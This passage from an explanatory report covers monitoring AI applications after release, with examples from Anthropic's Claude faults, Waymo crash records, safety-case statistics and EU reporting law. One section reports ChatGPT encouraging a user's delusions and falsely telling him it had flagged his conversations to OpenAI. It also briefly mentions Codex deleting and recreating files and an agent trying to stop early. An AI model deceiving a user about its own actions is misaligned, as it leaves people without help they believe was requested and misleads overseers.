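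The faults also varied by platform. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon and Google, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Neither the corrupted output nor the compiler bug affected those platforms. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different systems, so the complaints together looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

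The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that one of its systems sometimes dropped the most likely token, because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug, a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were turned on.

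Engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the bug on Google's chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The test replayed the same input through the same code and changed only the hardware.

Anthropic first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5. User reports later suggested that it affected Opus 3 too, and Anthropic added that model to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September. Ten minutes later, the company announced that it had identified the root causes. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. This was sensible for users, but it couldn't show whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4. The other two faults had also affected that model, so an improvement in early September could have come from any of the repairs.

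Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because they were too noisy to distinguish a working system from a slightly broken one. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. The routing error is the only problem for which it published the share of requests affected.

### What differed in 2026

When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out the servers that run its models, and with them most of the causes suspected the previous year.

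One of the three product changes behind the complaints also worked as intended, so a search for bugs would not have found it. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March because long periods of reasoning could make the application appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results much faster. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

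The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the application displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. The bug also forced the system to process old text again, and Anthropic believes this is why some users complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. A support team that sorted complaints by symptom would have separated these from the complaints about forgetfulness.

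The third change limited the model to 25 words between uses of a tool and 100 words in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found the problem by ablation, removing one line of the instructions at a time and running a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after its release. Unlike in 2025, Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by any of the three changes.

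### A suspect that only looked guilty

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code sessions from one user's logs. Claude wrote the analysis, which benvanik posted and InfoQ (2026) attributes to Stella Laurenzo. In early February, the agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited, but by mid-March it read only 2.0. Interruptions by the user rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

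The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Hidden reasoning passed 50% on 8 March, the same day users independently reported a drop in quality.

bcherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that logs with the reasoning hidden could easily give the impression that there was none. He pointed to two other changes: the arrival of adaptive thinking on 9 February and the lower default effort in early March. The user could have tested the theory by turning the display back on for half of the sessions, chosen at random.

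The user's work had changed at the same time. In February they ran one to three sessions at once. In March they ran more than ten across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, although the user typed about the same number of prompts. More projects and less supervision could have changed both the reading and the interruptions. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early logged 173 warnings from 8 March on and none before, but that difference may partly reflect when the user wrote the script.

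The user may have been right about the decline, since Anthropic later confirmed three problems. But reading had already fallen sharply by the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes behind those problems, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention adaptive thinking as a cause. We can't tell from the logs how much of that early decline came from adaptive thinking and how much from the user's new way of working.

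### Agents can change while the model stays the same

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its memory and the documents it retrieves, as well as its model. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and argue that agents often fail because of how these parts work together, and that their behaviour can drift as memory and workflows change. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether an agent remains acceptable over time. (The review counts papers and doesn't assess their quality.)

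From 1 October 2025, a security feature in OpenAI's Codex removed certain settings before Codex started. Programs that Codex ran on a user's computer needed those settings to find fast mathematical libraries or the graphics processor. Without the settings, the programs used slower methods and reported no error. In its January 2026 release notes, OpenAI acknowledged slowdowns of ten times or more and thanked the user who had traced the cause.

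*Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes how that user, Fitch, found the fault by comparing the settings inside Codex with those in his own terminal. One calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. Fitch wrote the page partly for recruiters and presents his achievement as favorably as he can, but the release notes confirm the main points.

The fault was present throughout OpenAI's October investigation. The team tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including releases from before and after the fault appeared in 0.43. But those tests probably ran on computers with a standard setup, and the fault occurred only when a new version ran on a computer with particular libraries in particular places. The provider would have to compare versions among users with that setup to detect it.

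A slow program is mostly a nuisance, but slowness could be dangerous in the medicines assistant, because its search of the official leaflets might time out and the model might then answer from memory. Some tool problems are risky in themselves. OpenAI found reports of Codex deleting and recreating a file it couldn't edit, and an interruption between the two steps could lose the file.

Memory can cause failures that are even harder to reproduce. Suppose the medicines assistant now asks users what else they take and remembers the reply. In June the man with flu tells it he takes nothing. In January he asks about the cold remedy, and the assistant doesn't ask what else he takes because it has saved his earlier answer. An engineer who asks about the cold remedy from a new account will see the assistant ask about other medicines, as it should.

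To reproduce the failure, the engineer needs the contents of the memory on that day, the version of each document retrieved and the reply from each tool. They can then change one of these at a time, for example by emptying the memory, and run each variation several times.

### What a provider cannot recover

If the log didn't record which server gave each answer, nobody can later calculate a complaint rate for each server, and starting to record it now won't help with past complaints. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. The user who analysed Claude Code had lost most of the detailed logs from January, which would have given a longer baseline. Even a complete record of the text may not reveal the cause, because an answer affected by Anthropic's compiler bug could look just like an ordinary poor answer.

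A company that builds its application on someone else's model may be unable to find or fix the cause of a fault. If the medicines assistant had used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own interface in August 2025, its operator's records would have shown some worse answers but no change in the model or instructions. Only two or three questions in a daily test of 300 would have gone to the wrong servers at first. The operator could have compared answers to the same questions on Amazon's platform, where fewer requests were misrouted, but it couldn't have seen the routing error or reversed it. Keeping to a fixed model version wouldn't have helped either, because the model hadn't changed.

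Model providers lack information too. They may see a request without knowing who is using the application or what happened afterwards. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

Some of the comparison is still possible under such limits. A provider can count conversations and complaints for each server or version without reading any text, if the groups are large enough not to identify anyone. It can also ask users who complain for permission to read the conversation, though this leaves out users who didn't notice a problem.

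The man with flu didn't notice one, and if privacy rules forbid linking his two conversations, the provider won't either.

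## How strongly a record of past use supports a claim of safety

A month without reported harm is stronger evidence that the medicines assistant is safe if many conversations took place that month and a harmful answer was likely to be noticed and reported.

### A month without a harm report

Suppose an application fails in a share *p* of its uses, and the uses are independent. The chance that *n* uses pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

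(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is close to e^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

If the provider knew that none of a million conversations contained a harmful answer, it could put the limit at 3 per million. But it knows only what people report. If a share *r* of failures leads to a report, each conversation produces a harm report with probability *rp*. The same reasoning then limits *rp* to 3/*n*, which gives:

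upper limit ≈ 3/(*rn*)

With a reporting rate of 2%, the limit is 3/(0.02 × 1,000,000), or 1.5 per 10,000. That is fifty times weaker than 3 per million, and the assistant's true rate of 1 per 10,000 is below it. At the true rate, 100 people get harmful answers each month, and the provider expects two reports. The chance of getting none is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so the provider would get no harm reports in about one month in seven.

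To support a claimed harm rate of one in a million, the assistant would need 150 million conversations without a harm report, which would take twelve and a half years. A pharmacist who read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations and found nothing harmful would learn as much as the provider does from a month without a harm report.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimated reporting rate, which usually comes from faults that are easier to notice. If the true reporting rate is 1%, the limit doubles to 3 per 10,000. Clustered failures also make the limit less reliable, because the conversations are then not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for clustering by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

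The 95% level is a convention, and a decision-maker could instead set the standard by how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is safe. That regulator needs 915 clean trials if the harm occurs in 1 trial in 100, and 92,097 if it occurs in 1 in 10,000. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, so it takes about 1.5 times as many uses, while ruling out a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many.

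### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis leave a much better record of their safety than chat assistants do, because US operators must report their crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

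In three of the five areas it had no serious crashes at all, so the 3/*n* rule applies directly:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes per million miles, human drivers | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for all three cities. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars' rate of serious crashes is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes on average over the distance the cars drove. They would have had none about 15% of the time, so the clean record there doesn't show that the cars are any safer than people.

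These are the company's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied an earlier part of the record, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

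The researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, then judge from the descriptions which of 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They decided that 22% would have been. The study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to disclose their mileage and the others hadn't. The institute's president concluded that the current system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

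A good average also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, covers cities where it almost never snows, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

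### Adding what was known before release

The 3/*n* rule leaves out everything the developer learned from design reviews and tests. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company relying on the rule needs 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. Waymo has driven almost that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and died after another car hit him.

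*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how earlier evidence can reduce the driving distance needed to support a safety claim. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a complete statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the driving record. Few people can defend a complete prior, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on it. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement that an assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal". Of all the priors that fit that statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the safety claim.

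In their example, the goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim is only that it is as safe as they are. After a record without deaths, the worst case has two possibilities. Either the car just meets the goal, or it is just slightly worse than a human driver. (A much worse car would probably have killed somebody by now.) The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and wants 95% confidence, which is 19 to 1. The miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1:

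miles needed = ln(19/9) / (claimed rate − goal) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million

That is a quarter of the distance under the 3/*n* rule. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, and the car must drive 476 million miles.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The assessor also needs grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by established methods. No amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about levels of risk below it.

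Failures greatly increase the amount of driving this method requires. After 43 deaths, it would take 78.9 billion miles to support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would require 6.4 billion.

Suppose the provider of the medicines assistant was 90% confident before release that fewer than 1 answer in 100 million is harmful, and it wants to claim that fewer than 1 in a million is. By the same formula, with a 2% reporting rate, it needs about 38 million conversations without a harm report instead of 150 million. But one month without a harm report would raise its confidence only from 90% to 90.2%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the provider's belief before release, which is badly wrong in this example because the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

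The record also has to contain enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a program that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. The program can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and it fails once after a long clean record. An assessor who learns only that the program failed once can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes.

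An assessor who knows that a failure was a false alarm, and has assumed a minimum only for the total failure rate, may never regain confidence in the program. A conservative assessor has to allow that a program good enough to pass might never raise false alarms, in which case this one isn't good enough. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the program look better, even when the assessor uses a conservative method. A support team that logs only "wrong answer" loses the same kind of detail. An assessor who does know the type can avoid the problem by justifying a small minimum rate for each kind of failure separately.

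### Proven in use

Safety engineers have long used service records to justify reusing a component. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety functions of electronic systems, allows a "proven in use" argument. For example, a manufacturer can rely on a pressure sensor's history if the sensor is the same version, the new conditions are close to the old ones, and the records would have captured its failures.

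The demand for similar conditions follows from how software fails. As Kläs and colleagues explain, conventional software in the same state gives the same output for the same input, so its faults don't occur at random. What varies is how often people supply the inputs that trigger them. The same program can have a very low failure rate with one group of users and a high one with another. (Language models add some randomness of their own, but they don't escape this problem.)

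The medicines assistant meets none of these conditions. Its failures mostly go unreported, and its users change with the season and the news. If the provider also updates it every month and restarts the count each time, the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that an absence of reports can support is 1.5 per 10,000, however long the assistant has been running.

Freezing the product for twelve and a half years would be impractical because the leaflets would go out of date and the provider couldn't repair faults. Freezing only the model wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic's server faults in 2025 affected models that hadn't changed.

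### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Most of an application usually stays the same after an update, so discarding its old record wastes relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how strongly that record supports a safety claim when the assessor is fairly sure that the application is no less safe in its new version or in a new city. Suppose self-driving cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in their first city, enough to support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers there.

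| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed there without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the car does no worse in the second city than in the first, supporting the claim for the second city takes more than twice as many miles as for the first. The assessor started out 90% confident that the car met its goal in the first city, but has no such direct confidence about the second. There is also a 20% chance that the car does worse in the second city, in which case the old record doesn't help. An extremely long clean record can even weaken the case, because it makes it more plausible that the first city was unusually easy.

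Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. They allow the assessor to have some direct confidence in the system in both the old and new settings. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim being assessed is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

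Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones, but other assumptions would give a different ratio. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little. The method so far covers only a change of environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates, the harder case for AI applications, to future work.

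How much the old record supports the safety of an updated version depends on the probability that the update made it no worse. Engineers' confidence is a poor guide to that probability. Anthropic's instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers, for example, had passed weeks of internal testing. A provider could instead estimate the probability from its own past updates. If audits showed that 4 of the last 20 had made the assistant worse, it should start from about 80%. At that level, the driverless car's old record added little support for the claim that the new version was safe.

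Another approach is to make a more limited safety claim at each stage of a release. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases a vehicle in stages and at each stage needs evidence only that it will probably run without failure for a limited period ahead. A small fleet's clean record then supports releasing a larger one, and an early failure affects few people. An assistant could similarly be released to 1% of its users first, but with a 2% reporting rate, that stage would have to rely on a pharmacist's checks because complaints would provide almost no evidence.

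### Field evidence that can refute a safety case

A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with its evidence and assumptions. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether its cars are ready and describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation.

Use can prove the assumptions behind a safety argument wrong, so the argument has to be kept up to date after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats this as a continuing activity for automated vehicles, and describes safety performance indicators as a known way to check whether the claims still hold. These indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that each indicator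 has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if the overall accident figures look good.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred, such as accidents. Leading indicators count things that tend to come earlier, such as outputs in which the system had little confidence. The medicines assistant's safety case could use these:

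| Claim | Indicator | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Users rarely combine overlapping medicines | Accounts that ask about two products with the same ingredient within a day | More than 100 a month |
| Answers follow the current leaflet | Time between a new leaflet and its use by the assistant | More than two days |
| At most 2% of use is outside the tested scope | Reviewers' random sample | A share clearly above 2% |
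| At most 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful | Pharmacist's audit | A rate clearly above 1 in 10,000 |

The man with flu would count toward the first indicator, even though he didn't complain and none of the answers he received was wrong. The provider would need permission to link conversations from the same account. A hundred such cases would refute the assumption, possibly before any of those people reached hospital.

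Herd and colleagues also update the confidence in a claim as measurements arrive. After *a* successes and *b* failures, they divide confidence into three parts:

belief = *a*/(*a* + *b* + 2), disbelief = *b*/(*a* + *b* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*a* + *b* + 2)

The paper's example is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. During operation, periods without a violation slowly raise the belief, while a violation immediately moves some of it to disbelief. The paper uses this rule instead of a standard Bayesian update because, with thousands of old successes, one new failure would barely change the result of a Bayesian update.

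They tested the method in a driving simulator, which has the position of every cone. A car on a real road has no record of the cones it failed to detect, so its indicator would need another source, perhaps a later and closer view of the same cones. Periods without a violation should raise confidence only if the monitor would have detected a violation had one occurred. This is the same problem as with the reporting rate.

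### Rare catastrophes and near misses

Some failures are so serious that even one in a hundred million uses would be too many, and no provider can wait for a record long enough to rule them out. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. Demonstrating that rate under the 3/*n* rule would require 30 billion miles without a death, about 110 times Waymo's total. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of their work, says that the conservative method, which draws on prior evidence, doesn't solve all the problems of such extreme targets but can provide enough confidence for more modest ones.

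The usual reply is that catastrophes have precursors, which happen often enough to count. *CUBICS* (2026) also rejects past use alone as proof against rare disasters, but it lists near misses among the evidence that can contribute to confidence in a safety claim. For the medicines assistant, a near miss might be a user writing "wait, I'm already taking paracetamol" when about to take a second dose.

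Near misses don't automatically tighten the limit, though. Suppose the provider finds 400 of them in a million conversations and, with perfect knowledge of what happened next, no liver injuries. The chance that a near miss becomes an injury is then at most about 3/400. Multiplying by the frequency of near misses gives:

(400/1,000,000) × (3/400) = 3/1,000,000

The provider would get the same limit by ignoring the near misses and counting a million conversations without an injury. To get a better limit, it needs separate evidence of how often a near miss turns into an injury. If hospital data showed that 1 in 1,000 such double doses causes serious harm, 400 near misses would imply about 0.4 injuries per million conversations.

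That conversion rate may not carry over from one system to another. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, 57 of them serious, or about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, 3 of them serious, or 60 for every serious one. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes. That estimate would have been too high, but the same method could give too low an estimate for another system.

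Zhao and colleagues make a related objection to a popular precursor, the number of times a human driver has to take over from a test car. They consider the trend useful for planning but not for supporting safety claims. Take-overs could become rarer because the car has improved or because the drivers have come to trust it too much.

Near misses show change much better than harm reports do. If an update doubled near misses from 400 to 800 a month, the provider would see it within weeks, while a rise in harm reports from two to four could easily be chance. Near misses also show how an injury could happen, so engineers can fix the cause without knowing the exact risk. Waymo stopped its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle roadworks, although federal data showed no such incident involving its cars in Phoenix.

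None of this covers a catastrophe whose precursors nobody has thought to count. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives some idea of how much remains unseen by dividing the number of faults reported exactly once by the total number of reports. In the earlier example of duplicates, 60 of the 90 reports described a fault that nobody else had reported, so about two thirds of the next reports should reveal a new fault.

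*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on the chance that the next test input will reveal a new type of failure. Testers can check the limit as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. The guarantee requires independent test inputs drawn from one fixed distribution, a condition that a live application won't meet for long. The limit also covers only how often new types of failure appear, not how severe they are, so one that appears once in a million uses could still be the most severe.

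A single bad update can also harm everyone who uses the application that day. If the application is updated monthly, a year without a disaster provides only 12 tests of this risk, even if it includes millions of conversations. From 12 safe updates, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of updates are disastrous.

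## Who must monitor, report and act on a warning

If an audit shows that more than 1 in 10,000 of the medicines assistant's answers are harmful, the provider's safety claim is false, but users are no safer until somebody changes the assistant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, warns that monitoring gives little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. A provider can arrange most of what operators need before the first alarm.

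### From a signal to a decision

For each assumption behind its safety claim, the provider can write down what would cast doubt on it, how much doubt is enough, what happens next and by when, and who decides. For the medicines assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses match the leaflet | Report of a dangerous dose | One credible report | Read the conversation and warn the user within two hours | Duty pharmacist |
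| Doses match the leaflet | Confirmed wrong doses for one medicine | Two | Suspend answers about that medicine at once | Duty pharmacist |
| Users rarely combine overlapping medicines | Accounts that ask about two products with the same ingredient within a day | More than 100 a month | Start asking users what else they take, within a week | Safety lead |
| Voice users come to no more harm than others | Betting test on complaints | Score of 5.3 | Replay 200 recordings within a week | Safety lead |
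| At most 2% of use is outside the tested scope | Reviewers' random sample | Clearly above 2% | Test the new use or block it within a month | Product manager |

The last column needs a named person and a deputy. The named person must be able to suspend a feature without asking whoever is responsible for its growth. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the software should carry out the response automatically.

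Responding to a warning can also do harm. According to the robotics survey, an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. If the medicines assistant stops answering questions about a painkiller, some people will guess the dose, so the message they get instead should at least tell them how to reach a pharmacist.

### Choosing the threshold

A false alarm costs the provider an unnecessary response. A missed failure costs the harm that the response would have prevented. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, responding is worthwhile when:

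*p* × harm prevented > cost of the response

The threshold for *p* is therefore the cost of the response divided by the harm prevented. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs £5 and a quick message to the user after a harmful answer prevents £2,000 of harm on average. The threshold is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags from the detector in the first section were correct, but that share is still more than three times the threshold. Checking all 10,089 flagged conversations would cost about £50,000 a month and prevent about £180,000 of harm.

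The same evidence can justify suspending part of an assistant but not all of it. Suppose a suspected error in one medicine's leaflet would, if real, cause £6,000 of harm a day, and turning a user away costs £1. If the assistant serves 33,000 people a day and covers 400 medicines, an average medicine comes up in about 83 conversations a day. Suspending answers about that medicine would cost about £83 a day, which is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1.4%. Shutting down the whole assistant would cost £33,000 a day, which wouldn't be worthwhile even if the error were certain. A provider that can switch off only the whole product will therefore tend to wait too long before acting.

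A provider puts a price on an injury when it decides how sure it must be that an answer was harmful before it pays for a check, even if it refuses to name that price. If it must be 95% sure before it spends £5 on a check, it is valuing the harm at about £5.26.

Because the provider also pays for the pharmacist, while the user suffers the injury, it has a reason to set the threshold too high. This is one argument for setting some of these rules by law.

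### When one report is enough

The betting test for complaints can't raise an alarm about voice users before the twentieth complaint, even if every complaint comes from a voice user. That delay is acceptable when deciding whether one group complains more than another, but it would be absurd to wait that long to act on a report that the assistant told someone to take a fatal dose.

One such report is enough to show that the failure happens, and there are probably other cases. At a reporting rate of 2%, each report represents about 50 harmful answers. The assistant gets two of these reports a month, so a provider that waits for a second one will wait about two weeks on average, while about 50 more people get a harmful answer.

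A report should count as "credible" on much less evidence than it would take to prove it. If the report was made inside the application, the pharmacist can check within minutes that the conversation exists and that the answer matches the user's description. That is enough to start the first response, which takes little effort, while stronger measures can wait until there is more evidence.

The report also has to reach a person. Fortune (2025) describes a man named Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged over a long series of conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the conversations in full and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged them to OpenAI. A user who believes that has no reason to look for a report button. An application should either file a report when a user asks, or say that it can't and explain how to send one.

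### Who knows what

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model, its own servers and updates | Who is asking, and what happened afterwards |
| Application operator | Conversations, complaints, software versions and tools | Changes inside the model, and injuries nobody reports |
| User | Their own circumstances, what they did next and any harm | Whether others had the same problem, and often whether the answer was wrong |
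| Outside researcher | Public posts, donated conversations and their own tests | The amount of use, and nearly all private conversations |

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a similar division. Privacy rules and fear of competitors can keep application developers from passing on what they know. Without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can also say that monitoring was another's job.

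Model providers commonly offer feedback forms, email addresses or community forums. Pratt and Tanjaya found that providers typically don't publish summaries of the feedback they receive, and disclose little about what they do in response. A user who reports a wrong dose may never learn whether anyone read the report, and outsiders can't tell how many other users reported the same problem.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should collect and connect these pieces. For the man with flu, that would mean linking his two questions to any hospital record of his liver injury.

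### What the law requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest monitoring duties to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which puts a system on the market, from the *deployer*, such as a hospital, which uses it.

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for monitoring it after sale and must actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

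Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

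These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. This right isn't limited to high-risk systems. However, a bad answer from an AI application isn't necessarily a breach, so it may not be grounds for a complaint.

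The high-risk duties might not apply to the medicines assistant at all. Answering questions from a leaflet isn't one of the listed uses, and whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Most general chat assistants are in a similar position, although the developers of their underlying models have separate duties.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet those duties. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists user feedback and anonymous reporting channels among the possible ways to monitor them. It also asks developers to tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report serious incidents. Deadlines for the developer's own first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, and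 the deadline for a death is 10 days.

Medical devices and automated vehicles have older reporting systems, which differ mainly in what triggers a report.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely causal link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 in some cases |
| US rules for medical device manufacturers | Information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
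| US order on automated vehicles (2025 version) | A crash with the automated system in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it | 5 days for the more serious crashes; monthly for many others |

The vehicle order has the simplest trigger, because a company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault. An equivalent rule for chat assistants would be hard to write. A crash is obvious and happens at a known moment, whereas someone may take a wrong dose days after reading an assistant's answer.

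The device rules cover malfunctions that haven't injured anyone yet, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Article 73 of the Act therefore wouldn't require a report if a pharmacist caught a potentially fatal answer before the user acted on it, though a rule like the one for devices would.

California has instead chosen a duty to warn a particular person. Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 and covers crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, says ChatGPT failed its tests in all three areas.

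### Oregon's guidance for state systems

The State of Oregon's two-page *User Feedback* (June 2026) is part of the state's policy on responsible use of AI. It says that AI systems the state has built or configured should measure satisfaction on each use and let both employees and the public give feedback that a human reviews.

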